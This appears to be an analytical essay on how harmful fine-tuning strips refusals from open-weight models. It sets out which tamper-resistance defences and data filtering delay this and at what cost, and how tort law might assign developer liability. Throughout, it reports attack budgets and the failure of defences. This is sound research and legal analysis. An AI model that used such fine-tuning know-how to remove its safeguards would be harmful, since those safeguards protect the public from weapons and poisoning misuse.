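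There were exceptions. VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 in every measurement. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable even before the attack, scoring 42.5% on ordinary questions, compared with 66.4% without the defence. On Qwen3 with VAA, the attacker's gain in harmfulness came with a large loss of ability. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of collapse in ability, but on Zephyr it mostly failed to. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

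Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay looks short, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. However, each attack was designed to start slowly, so the results do not show how little training an attacker would need.

The study used one set of harmful examples and ran each combination once. Given what Qi and colleagues found about random variation, a single run is weak evidence for the exact figures. If anything, it probably overstates how well the defences hold, since a real attacker would discard an unlucky run. None of the six defences works the way RepNoise does.

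### Longer simulated attacks

Developers have responded by simulating longer attacks during training. PATCHER, the defence that reuses each 300-step simulation for many corrections, has the best results of this kind. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, a June 2026 paper by PATCHER's developers, reports these results. Its main tests use a model with only 1.5 billion weights.

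They attacked it with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems, and repeated the attack five times. The attacked model then complied fully with 18.2% of the harmful prompts on one standard list, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This improvement is larger than any that Hossain and colleagues found under full-strength attacks.

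PATCHER's protection depends heavily on the attacker's data. The harmful examples in that attack came from the same collection that PATCHER's developers had used to simulate attacks, although they were different examples. With a second collection, the model complied with 37.1% of requests, compared with 70.4% after ordinary training. With a third, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit was gone. Protection also weakened as the number of examples increased, and an attacker can choose both the collection and the number of examples.

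In the same tests, the TAR model complied with 91.2% of requests, considerably more than the model with ordinary refusal training. This is limited evidence against TAR, because the testers were promoting a competing method and TAR's inventors designed it for larger models.

The paper's mathematical results do not establish how long a defence can last, so they neither confirm nor refute Casper and colleagues' view that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard.

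### The evidence for filtered training data

Filtering has withstood much longer attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that suggested dangerous biology knowledge. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

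The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments of text about biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. By the team's measure, filtering outperformed defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. The team compared it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, and with a version of circuit breaking that adds training against disturbed activations. They left out TAR, which they considered too resource-intensive and delicate to use.

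An attack of that size is large for these tests, but its 300 million fragments are about 1/1,800 of what each model had already been trained on. A well-funded attacker with a good library could run a larger one.

Circuit breaking made up for some of the filter's weakness against information supplied in the prompt, so the team recommends using the two together. But none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt, and someone who has the weights can use both.

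Another reason for caution is that the team trained its models only until they scored 50% on WMDP-Bio and did not try to match the best models of the same size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the biology it still knows. The developers also ran these tests themselves, as the developers of RepNoise and TAR did for their first results. Hossain and colleagues did not cover filtering because they studied only defences that make a model refuse.

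One independent result weakly supports filtering. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) compared eleven models during 500 steps of fine-tuning meant to bring out dangerous biology knowledge. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored best, although it has no special defence against tampering. They suggest that its carefully prepared synthetic training data might explain this, but did not test the idea.

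### What the defences cost in ordinary use

It is hard to require a precaution that ruins the product, so a defence's effect on ordinary performance matters as much as its resistance to tampering. The figures below are for models before any attack.

| Defence and model | Test | Without defence | With defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% | Qi and colleagues |
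| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Academic exam (MMLU-Pro) | about 45% | about 18% | Hossain and colleagues |
| CRL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Academic exam (MMLU-Pro) | about 45% | about 45% | Hossain and colleagues |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, Llama-3-8B models | Academic exam (MMLU-Pro) | 38–46% | 7–9% | Hossain and colleagues |
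| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Average of four tests | 66.4% | 42.5% | Zloczower and colleagues |

The results from Qi and colleagues are for the second version of TAR, which fixed the problem with the chat format. The fix caused a new problem. When they asked the model 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with nonsense. The model also fails nineteen out of twenty school mathematics problems. Few customers would want such a model, so a developer who left TAR out of a commercial release in 2024 had a good reason.

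As tested, TAR restricts only knowledge of biological weapons, and a developer who used it to reduce that danger would also have made the model less safe in other respects. The original model complied with 22.2% of a general set of harmful requests, compared with 58.3% with the first version of TAR and 32.2% with the second. The extra training had probably eroded the model's ordinary refusals.

These losses vary with the defence and its settings. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings and reduced the drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's academic exam score from 14 percentage points to 8. CRL caused almost no loss of ability but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering, which is a large part of its appeal.

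The defences also add computing time. In the PATCHER paper's measurements, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the simulated attacks run on separate processors. TAR took 2.5 times as long and Booster 3.3 times. Safety training is short compared with pretraining, so a large company could afford any of these.

### Harm plotted against effort

A witness who tells a court that a safeguard "works" or "fails" has left out the attack budget. It is more accurate to describe resistance as a curve that shows the worst outcome at each budget:

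$$H(b) = \max_{a \in A(b)} h(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \geq 0.9\,c_0$$

Here $b$ is the budget and $A(b)$ is the set of all attacks that cost no more than $b$. The harmfulness of the model after attack $a$ is $h(a)$, its general ability is $c(a)$, and $c_0$ is its ability at release. Hossain and colleagues used the figure of 0.9, but other values would be reasonable. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with more money can still choose a cheaper attack.

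No tester can try every attack in $A(b)$, so a test can only show that $H(b)$ is at least as high as the worst result found. A successful attack is therefore more informative than a failed one. Removing a safeguard in 500 steps proves that 500 steps are enough, but someone else might still succeed where a tester has failed.

The benefit of a defence is the gap between the model's curve with it and without it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster's advantage was 0.49 under the weak 64-step attack but largely disappeared under the strong one. Opposing expert witnesses could each accurately cite one of these results, so a judge would need to know which attack was closer to what the attacker in the case did.

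For this reason Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and ability throughout the attack, and attacking an undefended copy in the same way for comparison. They draw on a 2019 guide to testing machine-learning defences, in which Carlini and colleagues observe that few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts at improving an attack but not 1,000.

Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce the curve to one number. At regular points during the attack, they multiply the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong by its score on ordinary questions, then add up the results over 500 steps. A model that fails at step 400 therefore scores higher than one that fails at step 50. TAR came last of the eleven models. It got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong, whereas guessing would get 75% wrong, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer at all.

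Small differences in this ranking mean little, because each test had only 100 questions and the paper gives TAR's score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. A single number also doesn't show how long the protection lasted, which a court would want to know.

Even the number of steps can be misleading, because steps differ in size. PATCHER's developers used four examples per step in their attack, Zloczower and colleagues used eight, and Qi and colleagues used 32 or 64 against TAR. A 1,000-step attack with 64 examples per step goes through 64,000 examples, more than twice the 27,000 in the 3,375-step attack, which used eight per step. Anyone who claims that a model "resists 1,000 steps" needs to report at least the number of examples per step and the number of attempts.

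Qi and colleagues compare this kind of limited claim with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 safe must withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is useful for describing tests, but unlike a burglar, who has to finish before somebody comes, a person with a copy of the weights has no deadline. That person can also publish the altered model so that nobody else has to repeat the work. The resources that matter are therefore often those of the most persistent tamperer, even if the criminal in the case only downloaded the altered model.

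Most of the evidence comes from small models. Hossain and colleagues ran a few checks on larger ones and found them just as easy to alter. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight models in the same families. Neither of the larger models had an added defence, so these checks don't show whether any of the defences would protect large models.

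The tests also measure harm indirectly. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. StrongREJECT gives high scores to specific, convincing answers, which can still be wrong. A high score is good evidence that the safeguard is gone, but a family suing over a poisoning would still need a toxicologist to say whether the model's answer was useful to the poisoner.

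## Is the developer answerable for harm done with a copy someone else altered?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model that it has trained to refuse questions about poisons. A hobbyist removes the refusals and posts the altered copy online. A man who has never dealt with either of them downloads the copy, asks it how to poison a colleague, and follows the answer. The colleague dies, and her family sues the company, because the poisoner has no money and nobody can identify the hobbyist.

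Even if the company was careless, the family still has to prove duty and causation, and both are harder to prove because two other people made deliberate choices between the release and the death.

### Did the company owe the victim a duty?

American judges often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It binds a court only if that court adopts it. Under section 7 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm (2010), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. A bystander who merely fails to prevent a crime usually owes nothing. The company chose to publish the weights, which gave the poisoner something he could use, and that weakens any claim that it was only a bystander.

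Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows is very drunk. If the friend runs somebody over, no court would doubt that the car's owner was careless.

The Institute's comment on section 19 is more cautious about ordinary business. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes its examples of shops that sell cars and guns. A shop can foresee that some customers will drive badly or shoot people, but the Institute thought it would be "troublesome" to send every such claim to a jury, and that a judge should first decide, as a matter of public policy, whether the seller owes any duty. Courts have held, for instance,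 that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence.

A judge could treat publishing weights the same way, as a normal activity whose misuse is a matter for the police. The family would reply that a dealer sells a car to one person, whereas a published model is available to everyone and the company can't take it back.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that even the cautious version goes too far. They say that sections 19, 34 and 37 of the Restatement, read together, impose a general duty not to increase the risk that someone else will commit a wrong, and leave nearly everything else to the jury. Under that duty, a woman who meets a date in a bar that her violent former boyfriend visits could be liable if he attacks the date. Courts have rejected claims like this. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that some people who enable a wrong should pay, but only on narrower grounds that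 the case law already recognises. Their criticism, which was based on a 2005 draft, suggests that a court may not follow the Restatement.

### Car keys, guns and fertiliser

The drunk friend is a case of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. This doctrine fits the poisoning badly because the company knew that some people who downloaded its model would be criminals, but knew nothing about this man. It would fit better if the company had sent the weights privately to a customer with a history of making threats.

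Gun makers have faced similar claims for decades, because they also sell a lawful product they know some people will use to kill. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot by criminals no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns. The court considered the makers too remote from the crimes and worried about how many people could sue.

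In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The exceptions cover, among others, sellers who negligently entrust a gun and companies that knowingly break a law on sales or marketing. In 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of the children killed at Sandy Hook proceed with part of their case under the marketing exception, but rejected their entrustment claim. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute barred Mexico's suit against several American gun makers.

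The gun cases are therefore less relevant to AI than they seem, because many of the recent ones depend on a statute that does not cover AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026 several senators from both parties pushed to make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for misuse.

Two other cases are closer to the poisoning. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer after terrorists used fertiliser to bomb the plaintiff's buildings, finding no duty and no sufficiently direct causal link. The bombers had to convert the product before it was dangerous, much as the hobbyist had to alter the model. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), however, Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to stop thieves from taking anthrax and killing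 people with it.

The anthrax laboratory case is the better guide if the hobbyist only removed the model's refusals, and the fertiliser manufacturer case is better if he had to teach the model about poisons. Neither comparison is exact. The laboratory, for example, was supposed to keep its anthrax locked up, whereas the company published its weights deliberately.

### Ramakrishnan and Ng on who should pay

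Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, argues that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A victim might prefer products liability, which sometimes doesn't require her to prove carelessness, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. Products liability also covers only commercial sale or distribution. It may cover a company that gives its weights away to gain a business advantage, for example if free models increase demand for something else the company sells. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly does not cover a release with no commercial motive.

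He also opposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay however careful it had been. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. He expects virtually every court to reject that. The developer would bear all the costs of misuse while most of the benefits of good teaching went to other people, so it would have a reason to make the model less useful. In a negligence case, a court can take those benefits into account.

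A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. However, courts have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. The Third Restatement of Torts also excludes activities in common use, which could come to include releasing models with dangerous abilities, since more developers will soon have them.

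Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, would shield developers of base models from liability altogether. He argued in a June 2024 post that liability should attach to applications that meet particular customers' needs, not to the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which somebody can build into a blender or a guided bomb. If the motor's manufacturer were liable for every bomb, it might stop making useful motors.

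Ng's rule works well when a business stands between the developer and the victim. If a hospital carelessly fine-tunes a model and it misdiagnoses patients, the hospital chose how to use the model, could have tested the altered version, and can buy insurance. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university fine-tunes a diagnostic model badly. He similarly doubts that the original developer should pay unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

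The rule works less well for the poisoning, because no business came between the developer and the poisoner. The poisoner typed a question into a model that the developer had already trained to answer questions, so apart from the developer, the only people to sue are a prisoner with no money and an anonymous hobbyist. A model may also contain detailed knowledge of poisons that its developer could have left out, whereas a motor is no more useful to a bomb-maker than to anyone else.

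Ramakrishnan calls a rule of no liability for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he offers little direct support for this and expressly leaves the limits of liability for another occasion. His article is therefore more persuasive against strict liability than against Ng. He also concedes much of what worries Ng. A general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that a developer can't foresee them all or easily insure against them, so courts may need to narrow the duty or dismiss weak claims early. They might, for instance, recognise a duty where a model helps with weapons that could kill thousands, but not where it helps with fraud. The poisoned colleague's family could then lose because the developer owed them no duty.

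### Do the crimes of others break the chain?

If the judge recognises a duty, the company will say that it didn't remove the model's safeguards or poison anyone. Judges once often held only the last wrongdoer before the injury liable. Under section 34 of the Restatement, a defendant is instead liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless, even if someone else's independent act contributed.

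Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the limit with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. The train driver has plenty of time to stop but hits the car out of malice. The car's manufacturer is not liable because a murderous train driver is not one of the dangers that make it careless to sell cars that stall. Under section 34, the driver's malice matters only because nobody could have expected it, so the manufacturer would also not be liable if a sinkhole swallowed the car.

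A crime committed with a model stripped of its refusals is different, because refusals exist to prevent crimes. A company that trains its model not to explain poisoning has evidently considered that someone might use it to poison people. It would also struggle to call the hobbyist's conduct surprising, given how common altered models are. *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires a defendant who blames a third party to prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find that party's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary.

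The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts that a state appeals court, in a case against a taxi company, also stated that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm fell within the foreseeable risk. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe this as the modern trend and note that AI companies' own public warnings make it easier to call misuse foreseeable. But they add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. They expect American states to disagree about AI misuse, as they have about mass shootings.

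Section 34 still protects the company in some cases. Suppose its only carelessness was leaving detailed virology in the training data, and the man used the model to write a threatening letter that gave his colleague a heart attack. The letter had nothing to do with virology, so the harm lies outside the risk that made the release careless.

When liability depends on foreseeability, a company that measures how quickly its model's refusals can be removed creates evidence that it expected someone to remove them. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is one reason he wants regulation as well as liability.

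Even if the family wins, the jury may divide responsibility among the company, the hobbyist and the poisoner. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, a jury that puts most of the blame on the poisoner could leave the family with a small award.

### Would she have died anyway?

Under section 26 of the Restatement, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it (Reynolds and Scales, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, 2010). The family has to show that this is more likely than not, which courts often express as a probability above 50% (Robertson, 2009). The family must also connect the death to the careless part of the company's conduct. If the release was acceptable and the company was careless only in using weak safeguards, the family has to prove that better safeguards would have saved her.

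Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact* describes a parallel case in which a speeding train hit a car. The engineer testified that he couldn't have stopped in time even at 25 miles per hour. If he was right, the speeding did not cause the collision, however careless it was.

The family's problem can be written as a simple formula:

$$P(\text{death averted}) = s\,(1 - r)$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a better safeguard would have kept every working altered copy away from the poisoner until the day of the crime. Given that it had, $r$ is the probability that he would still have killed her with help from another model, a library or a search engine. The family needs a result above 0.5. The numbers that follow are invented.

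If $s$ is 0.8 and no comparable model exists, so that $r$ is only 0.1, the result is 0.72 and the family succeeds on this point. If another developer has published an equally capable model with no safeguards, the poisoner might well have found it. That raises $r$ to 0.5 and lowers the result to 0.4, so the claim fails even though the company was just as careless.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the available alternatives. Regulators assess it before a release, for all users together, while a court would assess it after a crime, for one offender. The court would judge foreseeability by what the company knew when it published the weights, but causation by the alternatives the offender had at the time of the crime. A company that releases the most capable open-weight model in the world may therefore have its best defence on causation a few months later, when competitors have caught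 up.

Judges may be reluctant to accept the defence that the poisoner could have used another developer's model. If ten developers each publish an unprotected model, each can point to the other nine, and no victim can recover from any of them. Courts already make an exception when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house, and they hold whoever started each fire responsible. The comparison is imperfect, because both fires reached the house but the poisoner used only one model. The company would also have to offer some evidence of what he would have done without its model, since the existence of other models does not prove that he knew how to find them.

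The other probability, $s$, may be even harder for the family. Because the poisoner did not strip the model himself, the safeguard had to stop the hobbyist and everyone else who might have posted an altered copy in time, not just the poisoner. A safeguard that takes two weeks to remove protects only victims attacked within those two weeks.

Van der Merwe and colleagues find it plausible that the developer would be liable in their example of a criminal who uses a model to write a computer worm. But the example assumes that "reasonably effective safeguards" would have stopped him. For open-weight models, that is disputed, and the company's lawyer would cite the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, in which every defence failed. The family would have a better case if the company had failed to filter its training data, although the evidence for filtering concerns biology and not ordinary poisons.

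The family could instead argue that the company should not have released the weights at all. The hobbyist would then have had nothing to strip, so $s$ is 1 and only the alternatives matter. This argument makes causation easier to prove, but it also makes it harder to prove that the company was careless.

Ramakrishnan answers that American judges often relax the rules on causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts have also presumed that an injured person would have heeded a warning the manufacturer never gave. These rules help plaintiffs when nobody can know what would have happened, but much less when the defendant has test results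 showing that the missing safeguard would have failed.

The family must first prove which model the poisoner used, and a model run on a private laptop may leave no record. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, which is riskier but also makes claims harder to prove. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can treat an unjustified choice of open release as careless in itself.

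### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on a developer's liability for harm done with a fine-tuned open-weight model. The nearest American decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a hosted chatbot. In that lawsuit, over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims against the chatbot company and let some claims against Google proceed. The family alleged that Google had supplied a component of the chatbot and helped integrate it. According to AI Laws, a legal blog, the judge considered whether the defendants' conduct had created a foreseeable "zone of risk".

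Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes from the ruling that developers of underlying models could face similar claims. That is possible, but the judge decided only that the family could try to prove its allegations, and the parties settled in January 2026. Google had also allegedly worked with the chatbot company, whereas a publisher of weights may never know who alters them.

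Newer lawsuits also concern models that stayed under their developer's control. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over experimental models that attacked another company's systems. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Neither suit will settle what duty a developer has once it has given up control of the weights.

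### The same case in England

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many of their points to apply in Britain, but an English court would probably be more reluctant to find a duty. English law generally does not require people to prevent strangers from harming one another. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owners of an empty cinema were not liable when vandals started a fire there that damaged nearby buildings. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in it, and a thief drove off and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim by the cyclist's husband.

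There are exceptions, for instance where the defendant had control over the wrongdoer or created the danger. The family would rely on *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), in which police officers arrested a suspect in a busy street and the struggle knocked over an elderly pedestrian. The Supreme Court held that the officers owed her a duty because their own actions had put her at risk. The family would point out that publishing weights is also an action. The company would answer that the officers could see the pedestrian and the suspect, while it did not know the poisoner or his victim.

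A deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation in England too, unless the duty was meant to prevent that kind of crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who left a customer's house unlocked had to pay for what a thief took.

English courts also ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor failed to examine a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea. The man had swallowed arsenic and died a few hours later. The doctor had been negligent, but the man's widow lost her claim because he would almost certainly have died even with proper treatment.

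## How much care is reasonable when every known safeguard can be removed?

To prove breach, the poisoned colleague's family must identify something the company should have done and didn't. The best-known American test for this comes from a case about a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states.

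### An unattended barge

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of the barge *Anna C* should bear part of the loss when it sank in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Two men working from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines badly at a Manhattan pier. The barge drifted away with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull. Its attendant, called a bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody knew it was leaking. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat.

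Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases, so he named three things that determine how careful an owner must be. They are the probability that the barge breaks away ($P$), the size of the resulting injury ($L$), and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L$$

Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. He concluded only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

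In United States v. Carroll Towing, a bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but he would have noticed the leak in time to save the one that sank. Judge Learned Hand also thought the owner should have expected other people to handle the lines carelessly in a busy wartime harbour. The law can therefore require a precaution that only limits the damage, even when someone else causes the accident. A safeguard that only delays a tamperer can still have value under Hand's test.

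Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a court should compare the burden of each one with the harm it would prevent in addition to the precautions already in place:

$$B < e \times P \times L$$

Here $P \times L$ is the expected harm that remains, and $e$ is the share of it that the new precaution would prevent.

### Three precautions against an invented disaster

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a published model could help someone cause $50 billion of harm, and the probability of this is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $5 million. The developer considers three precautions:

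- **Tamper-resistant training** costs $2 million and prevents 5% of the expected harm.
- **Filtering the pretraining data** costs $1 million and prevents 40%.
- **Withholding the weights** and offering only a hosted model prevents 90%, since someone might still steal the weights or misuse the hosted version. The public loses $20 million of benefits from open weights.

Most of that $20 million is other people's loss, but it still counts as a burden. Ramakrishnan quotes the Second Restatement of Torts, which weighs a risk against the social utility of the defendant's conduct.

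| Precaution | Burden | Harm prevented at 1 in 10,000 | Harm prevented at 1 in 1,000, judged alone | Harm prevented at 1 in 1,000, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | $2m | $0.25m | $2.5m | $1.5m |
| Data filtering | $1m | $2m | $20m | – |
| Withholding the weights | $20m | $4.5m | $45m | $27m |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, only data filtering prevents more harm than it costs. A developer that filtered its data and published the weights would have taken reasonable care, even without tamper-resistant training.

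At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 million, and all three precautions pass if the court judges each alone. But once the developer has filtered the data, only $30 million of expected harm remains. Tamper-resistant training then fails, because it would cost $2 million and prevent only $1.5 million of that harm. Withholding the weights still passes, because it would cost $20 million and prevent $27 million. A reasonable developer would therefore filter the data and withhold the weights.

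In this example, the developer should not publish the weights with tamper-resistant training at any probability. Publishing with filtered data is reasonable up to a probability of about 1 in 1,350, and above that the developer should withhold the weights. Once the data is filtered, tamper-resistant training is worth its cost only above 1 in 750, where the developer should already be withholding the weights. If open weights were worth $100 million to the public, the developer should use both safeguards and publish at probabilities between 1 in 750 and about 1 in 260. The duty to add tamper resistance therefore depends partly on how valuable openness is, as well as on how well the safeguard works.

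The example also assumes that tamper-resistant training prevents 5% of the harm that remains after filtering. If both safeguards protect against the same biological weapons, the training may add less protection. It may also add more, as circuit breaking did when O'Brien and colleagues combined it with filtering.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Barges break loose in harbours often enough for an experienced judge to have some idea of the risk. There is no comparable record of disasters caused with open-weight models, so the parties would have to rely on experts' estimates.

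Suppose experts think the probability of disaster is most likely 1 in 10,000, but give a 5% chance that it is 1 in 200. The average is about 1 in 2,900. Only this average probability matters when calculating the expected loss, so the developer may still publish the weights after filtering. But if the chance that the higher figure is correct exceeds 13%, the developer should withhold them. Experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 15%.

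The case for filtering holds even with much larger errors. At 1 in 10,000, filtering would still be worth its cost if it prevented 21% of the harm instead of 40%. The case for tamper-resistant training can depend on very small differences. At 1 in 1,000, with filtering already in place, the training is worth its cost if it prevents 7% of the remaining harm but not if it prevents 5%. No published test can distinguish between those two figures, because none measures how many crimes a safeguard would prevent.

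The burden is uncertain too. The $2 million for tamper-resistant training covers only the developer's costs, but some defences also make a model much worse at mathematics or programming. If that cost users another $10 million, the training would fail the test at 1 in 1,000 even without filtering. The cost of filtering should also include what vaccine researchers lose.

A jury may never see this arithmetic. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard instruction, which asks jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The arithmetic is more useful to expert witnesses and to lawyers negotiating a settlement. Jurors who can't choose between two experts' probability estimates may look instead at what other developers do.

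### Radios on tugboats

Hand had considered common practice fifteen years before the *Anna C* case, in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank some of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. According to the extract that the economist Whitney gives his students, only one towing company supplied radios. The others relied on their crews' own sets, which Hand described as partly toys.

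The tugs' owner had therefore done what most of its competitors did and still lost the case. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can require more because, as the Second Circuit held, some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

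This idea was not new. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand cited an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in a gale with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. But he left open whether custom should decide if a bargee must stay aboard at night. A judge has less reason to override an industry's custom if it reflects a sensible compromise.

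If the company said that no other developer used tamper-resistant training, the family's lawyer would cite *The T. J. Hooper*. The comparison is weak because Hand stressed that a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable if maintained, while tamper-resistant training has not proved reliable so far.

Filtering is closer to the radio because it is cheap and seems to leave a model's unrelated abilities intact. But the evidence that filtering works is still limited, while a radio's ability to receive weather forecasts was well established by 1932.

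### What developers do now

An industry custom is hard to prove when developers behave so differently. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing.

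Meta had a written safety framework when it released Llama 4 in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the model against it, and the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral, the leading French developer, offered only an easily removed filter on user input and no further tests of dangerous capabilities. When Google launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had tested whether the model could help make harmful substances because its scientific performance had improved, and had found a low risk.

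Özcan and colleagues also compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might increase the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated R1 outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek published the model's weights. General benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, as Özcan and colleagues partly acknowledge, so the comparison shows that the two companies had different policies but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

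OpenAI went furthest towards testing for tampering. It announced that it would assess its planned open-weight model under its safety framework, then delayed the release over safety concerns. When it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system.

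The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what those models could do overall. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

This kind of study suits the Hand test better than a count of refusals does, because it estimates how much more harm someone could do with an altered copy, which is what a court needs for $P \times L$. Its weakness is that a company tested its own product and set its own threshold. The comparison with other open-weight models could also mislead if every developer used it, because each release could add only slightly to the risk while the total grew large.

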